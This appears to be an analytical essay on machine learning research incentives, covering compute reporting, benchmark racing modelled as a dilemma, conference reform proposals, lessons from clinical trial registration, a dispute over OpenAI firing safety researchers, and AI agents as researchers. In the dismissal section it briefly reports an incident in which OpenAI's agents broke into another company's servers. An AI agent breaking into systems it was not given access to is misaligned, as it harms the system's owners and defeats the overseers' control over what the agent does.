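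Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, point out that such figures give an idea of the work's environmental impact and show other researchers whether they could afford to repeat it. At the time, authors generally didn't report them.

On the NeurIPS checklist, authors now state whether their paper gives enough information about hardware, memory and running time for others to reproduce each experiment. Under the guidelines, they should also report the total compute and whether the project used more than the reported experiments did, including failed runs. That would cover the number of hyperparameter experiments, $H$. Authors don't have to report electricity use or emissions.

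Readers could roughly estimate the energy used from the number of chips, their power draw and the running time. Eight chips drawing 700 watts each for 100 hours use 560 kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling. If the researchers made 20 such runs and reported only one, they used 11,200 kilowatt-hours in total.

The same two papers show how far authors can depart from the guidelines. Xu and colleagues answer "No" on compute because an ordinary computer can run their method, and that explanation gives a reader concerned about environmental impact most of what they need. Vu and Watson answer "Yes" but write that they can't give a total because the computing power available to them kept changing. They also withhold some details until publication to stay anonymous. Neither project appears to have used much electricity, so the missing numbers matter little. Finding out how often papers on compute-heavy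 projects include a total would require reading the justifications and appendices as well as counting the answers. NeurIPS publishes the completed checklists with its accepted papers, so anyone with the time could do this.

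## What would it take to shift the norms?

A student who spends a year checking whether a benchmark is valid has fewer papers to show a hiring committee than a classmate who spent the year raising benchmark scores. The checking helps everyone who uses the benchmark, and the classmate faces less competition, while only the student's job prospects suffer. Most of the reforms conferences have tried leave these incentives in place and rely on researchers' goodwill.

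### A dilemma or a coordination problem

Suppose a researcher in Lagos and another in Lyon each choose between racing for a benchmark record and checking the benchmark itself. The table shows the career benefit to the Lagos researcher, in invented units. The same numbers apply to the Lyon researcher.

| Situation | Lagos races | Lagos checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma, Lyon races | 1 | 0 |
| Dilemma, Lyon checks | 4 | 3 |
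| Coordination problem, Lyon races | 1 | 0 |
| Coordination problem, Lyon checks | 2 | 3 |

The two versions differ only in the value of a record that nobody else is chasing. In the dilemma, reviewers still prize such a record, so Lagos gets one unit more by racing than by checking, whatever Lyon does. Both researchers race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had checked. In the coordination problem, reviewers have lost interest in such a record, so Lagos does better by checking if Lyon also checks.

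Let $q$ be the probability that the Lagos researcher assigns to Lyon checking. Checking is worth $3q$ on average in both versions. In the dilemma, racing is worth $(1-q)+4q = 1+3q$, which is always more than checking. In the coordination problem, racing is worth $(1-q)+2q = 1+q$, so checking is better when $q$ is above one half.

A believable joint announcement can solve a coordination problem because nobody gains by going back on it. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, each researcher gains by breaking the promise, so somebody has to change the incentives. For instance, a funder could make checking worth more than one extra unit.

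Machine learning probably has some of both, but the interviews with language researchers suggest it is closer to the dilemma, because the researchers expected reviewers to ask for state-of-the-art comparisons whatever other authors did. So a pledge among authors would probably fail, and tens of thousands of authors could hardly check whether the others were keeping it. It makes more sense to start with the people who hand out the rewards.

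### Changing what reviewers reward

Lotfi and colleagues argue that safety lacks the agreed standards of success that made capability benchmarks work. They want conferences to rank papers in several ways, for example by novelty and by benchmark performance, and to accept the best papers from each ranking.

Suppose a conference can accept two of three papers, each scored out of ten for novelty and performance. A paper from Lagos scores 9 for novelty and 4 for performance. One rival scores 6 and 8, and the other scores 7 and 7. If the organisers average the scores, both rivals get in with 7 and the Lagos paper is rejected with 6.5. If they instead rank novelty and performance separately and accept the top paper in each, the Lagos paper gets in for novelty and the paper with an 8 gets in for performance. The paper with two sevens is rejected, so separate rankings disadvantage work that is good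 all round.

They also propose a partial lottery. Reviewers would first reject papers below a basic standard, and organisers would then draw lots among those too close to separate. Adding more reviewers doesn't cancel the error if they are all hurried and go by the benchmark score. Chance already decides a good deal, since the second NeurIPS committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. An open lottery would at least keep benchmark scores from settling the closest decisions. But it would also reward volume, because a laboratory with ten passable papers would have ten entries in the draw, so organisers would probably need to limit submissions.

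Their third proposal, long-horizon funding, is the least developed. They want exploratory work to be funded for a limited period and its results then assessed, but they don't say how long the period should be or who should pay. Their example is the LSTM, a neural network for processing sequences, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997. It attracted little attention for years while other methods did better on benchmarks, and later powered voice assistants.

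One objection is that protected venues would shelter bad research, and Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can tell in advance which neglected ideas deserve to survive. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will matter. The comparison justifies supporting some variety but doesn't help anyone decide how much. Their examples are also all ideas that eventually succeeded. One is generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The 2014 paper on them didn't claim better results than existing methods and one reviewer had doubts, but the conference accepted it, so the existing system does sometimes let such work through.

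*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a different standard of evidence. A paper should start from an idea about how a system works, derive a "signature" (a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right), and describe an experiment designed to detect it. In an invented example, analysis of a very simple network suggests that a language model sticks more closely to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer. The signature is that the model's text becomes more similar to the prompt as prompt length increases, and a flat or falling trend would refute the idea. To test this, the researcher cuts prompts of 10 to 200 tokens from 200 private documents and gives them to several models whose parameters anyone can download, using an older type of network that lacks the mechanism in question as a control.

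A university group could afford this experiment. Diaz-Rodriguez tells reviewers not to ask automatically for larger models when a paper makes no claim about them, a request that one of the interviewed researchers complained about. The older network is a weak control, though. If it is also much smaller than the others, its size could explain the difference.

Some researchers trust benchmarks more than tailored experiments because an author can tune a private test, even unconsciously, until it confirms a favoured hypothesis. Diaz-Rodriguez answers that explicit signatures and controls can make such tests at least as rigorous. That is true if the author commits to the signature before seeing the data, since looking at twenty patterns and calling the clearest one a signature tests very little.

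The third proposal, from *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025), is that authors should defend their "social claims", meaning statements about a method's practical or social benefits, with evidence suited to those claims. One paper on recognising faces in surveillance footage described such technology as a "convenient and non-intrusive" way of identifying people. Police in the United States later arrested Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. A benchmark score could not have shown that the technology was convenient. Birhane and colleagues found that even influential papers rarely explain rigorously how the research would meet a social need.

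Kou and colleagues answer three objections:

- **Social questions are not a machine learning researcher's job.** They reply that researchers can justify their own claims without becoming social scientists. They add that outside pressure can improve science, as when AIDS activists in the 1980s objected to drug trials on uniform groups of patients and researchers developed a second valid design closer to ordinary medical practice.
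- **Authors could simply delete the claims.** They think readers and funders would infer the benefits anyway.
- **Nobody knows how to enforce this.** They accept that the route from a general claim to a particular harm is hard to trace, but not that this justifies doing nothing.

The second reply is too quick. A funder may still imagine a benefit that a paper doesn't mention, but can no longer cite the paper as evidence for it. The third objection is the most serious. Kou and colleagues use a definition of accountability that requires somebody to be able to question researchers, judge their answers and impose consequences. The AIDS activists had an obvious stake in particular trials, but no comparable group has such a stake in a general method for training networks. Kou and colleagues propose research programmes to collect common types of social claim, with the evidence that suits each, and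 to develop diagrams linking claims to evidence, but they don't propose an enforcer.

Conference organisers could introduce separate rankings or a lottery on their own, but the other two proposals would require thousands of reviewers to change what they ask for.

### When medicine changed its rules

Medical researchers once had much the same freedom to choose a favourable measure after seeing their results. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. If the drug does nothing, and each of ten independent outcomes has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, the chance of at least one apparent success is $1-0.975^{10}$, or about 22%. Trial registration limits this freedom by having researchers enter in a public database the primary outcome by which they will judge the treatment.

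*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute for heart, lung and blood research. (Robert Kaplan, a health researcher, is not the Jared Kaplan of the scaling laws.) Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials were in the registry before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

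Another finding makes registration a plausible cause. Twelve of the 25 later trials had significant positive results on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to present those as the main result, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, not far below the earlier share.

But Kaplan and Irvin say they can't establish what caused the drop. All of the later trials were registered before publication and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain it. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. Some researchers may have registered partway through their trials, since the listed start dates show that 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000.

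Wider studies suggest a smaller effect. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials of the same treatments. Trials not registered in advance reported odds ratios about 19% more favourable to the treatment, but the 95% interval ran from 35% more favourable to 2% less. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* found favourable results in 64% of registered trials and 89% of unregistered ones. That comparison included only 35 unregistered trials, and researchers who don't register may differ in other ways. Since most of the registered trials still found a benefit, registration alone is unlikely to bring a field's share of favourable results down to 8%.

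Clinical trial registration spread because leading medical journals acted together. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, a group of them announced in September 2004 that they would not publish ongoing trials that researchers had failed to register by September 2005. A researcher could no longer avoid the rule by sending the paper to another journal in the group. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* describes a peak in Japanese registrations around that deadline, followed by more than two years at under 40 a month. Part of the peak was a backlog of trials already under way, so the fall doesn't prove that researchers lost interest. Even so, Dechartres and colleagues found that only 52% of the trials in their sample that began in or after July 2005 had been registered in advance.

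Compliance with the law has also been poor. American rules require most trials to report results within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that 40.9% of 4,209 trials met the deadline, and 63.8% had reported at all. The regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), could fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day, but Goldacre said in European Pharmaceutical Review's *Less than half of US clinical trials comply with reporting regulations* that, to the team's knowledge, it had never fined anyone. The FDA does now send warnings, and *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two companies received letters in October 2026. The heart institute was in a stronger position than either the journals or the FDA because it paid for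 the trials and helped run many of them.

Much of how preregistration works in drug trials doesn't carry over to everyday machine learning. A drug trial takes years and has a first patient, so its starting date is hard to fake. A researcher can train a digit classifier in a few hours, look at the result, and then register the experiment as if it hadn't been run. Registering each of several hundred small runs would also produce a lot of paperwork that nobody would read.

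Preregistration would suit large evaluations, especially those that officials rely on. Before testing began, a developer would register the version of the model, the test, the scoring rule and the number of variants it planned to try, and an independent tester would publish every result. A company could no longer try 27 variants and show only the best. The European Commission comes closest to being able to enforce such a rule, since it can already demand documents from developers and fine them. Organisers who adopted the rule should expect fewer impressive results, and would have to accept that as a sign it was working.

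### Who could change the rewards

Funders can act before a researcher has put a year into a project. An American defence agency made benchmarks standard in the 1980s by tying grants to them, and a funder today could tie grants to validity studies in the same way. Stanford's ethics panel got researchers to answer its questions partly because the university held back the grant until they did.

Public compute programmes, in which governments give university researchers time on chips they couldn't afford, have similar influence over large academic experiments. Unlike a conference, the operator of a computing centre can measure every run, including the failed ones that authors tend to leave out of their papers. It could publish the total compute each project used without asking authors to fill in another form. But this wouldn't cover researchers who buy computing time elsewhere.

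Conferences have the most direct influence on papers, but they face a coordination problem. If NeurIPS alone stopped rewarding benchmark records, authors could send those papers to ICML or ICLR. The medical journals avoided this problem by announcing their rule together, and a few large conferences could do the same.

Hiring committees are harder to organise because every department has its own. One suggestion in a University of Oxford article on missing trial results is that universities consider complete reporting when they evaluate researchers, which could have a "signalling effect" on colleagues. Machine learning departments could consider validity studies in the same way. If a committee read only a candidate's best paper, a student would gain nothing by having four papers instead of one. But a student who wrote only validity studies would still risk finishing with none accepted. In the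 earlier example, if conferences raised the acceptance rate for validity studies from 20% to 40%, the student's chance of at least one acceptance in two years would rise from 36% to 64%. Committees and conferences would therefore have to change together to make writing only validity studies reasonably safe.

### Reaching work inside companies

Companies don't need a conference's approval to release a model, but academic norms still influence them in some ways. They hire people trained at universities, many of whom want to publish. Companies also use outside tests, so criticism of a test can change what they report. After Singh and colleagues exposed private testing on Chatbot Arena, LMArena promised clearer rules about it.

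European law may give academic norms of evaluation more force. The EU's code of practice defines "state of the art" testing partly by the forefront of research, so if researchers came to agree that a sound evaluation needs evidence of construct validity, a company would find it harder to justify a test without it. But Lotfi and colleagues warn that poor assumptions about evaluation become much harder to revise once lawmakers adopt them. Both are reasons to settle what makes a good test before more rules depend on the answer.

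A norm against needless scale has no comparable route into companies, which answer to customers and investors on that question.

Outsiders also depend on employees to learn what happens inside AI companies. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

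The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, the evaluator hired to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

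Without the messages and the policies, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly right, since somebody can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. Companies do have secrets worth protecting, including ones that would help an attacker, but staff who work with outside evaluators need to know beforehand what they may share. A company could agree on this in writing with the evaluator, and an independent body could review any dismissal of staff over their contact with it. Protecting staff also matters for norms, because a norm that most of them dislike can survive if they keep their doubts quiet.

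### When AI systems do the research

AI agents are well suited to the existing competition because a benchmark gives them an automatic score to improve. Bertran and colleagues' agents repeatedly set records this way. But no automatic score shows whether the benchmark itself is valid.

Agents could widen or narrow the advantage of benchmark papers, depending on which kind of work they speed up more. In the earlier example, benchmark papers brought four times as many acceptances a year as validity studies when authors didn't resubmit. Suppose agents cut the time for a benchmark paper from six months to one and for a validity study from twelve to six, with the same chances of acceptance. Benchmark papers would then bring 4.8 acceptances a year and validity studies 0.4, a ratio of twelve to one. If agents instead cut the benchmark paper to three months and the validity study to two, the rates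 would be 1.6 and 1.2, a ratio of four to three.

Some evidence supports the pessimistic case. Lotfi and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers by Hao and colleagues (2026), which found that scientists who use AI tools produce more while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. The finding is only a rough guide, because most of those tools were much simpler than today's agents and scientists may have adopted them first in fields that already had plenty of data. If papers took less work to produce, reviewers would also have more of them to read and less time for each one.

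A good deal of research work is neglected because it is tedious. AI agents could rerun published experiments, search a benchmark for wrong answers, or run dozens of models on dozens of tests to see which tests agree. They could also read the justifications in every checklist NeurIPS has published and identify the compute-heavy projects that don't report their total compute. People would still have to check a sample of the agents' findings, and someone would have to request the work. A funder could do that now for far less than the cost of training a large model.
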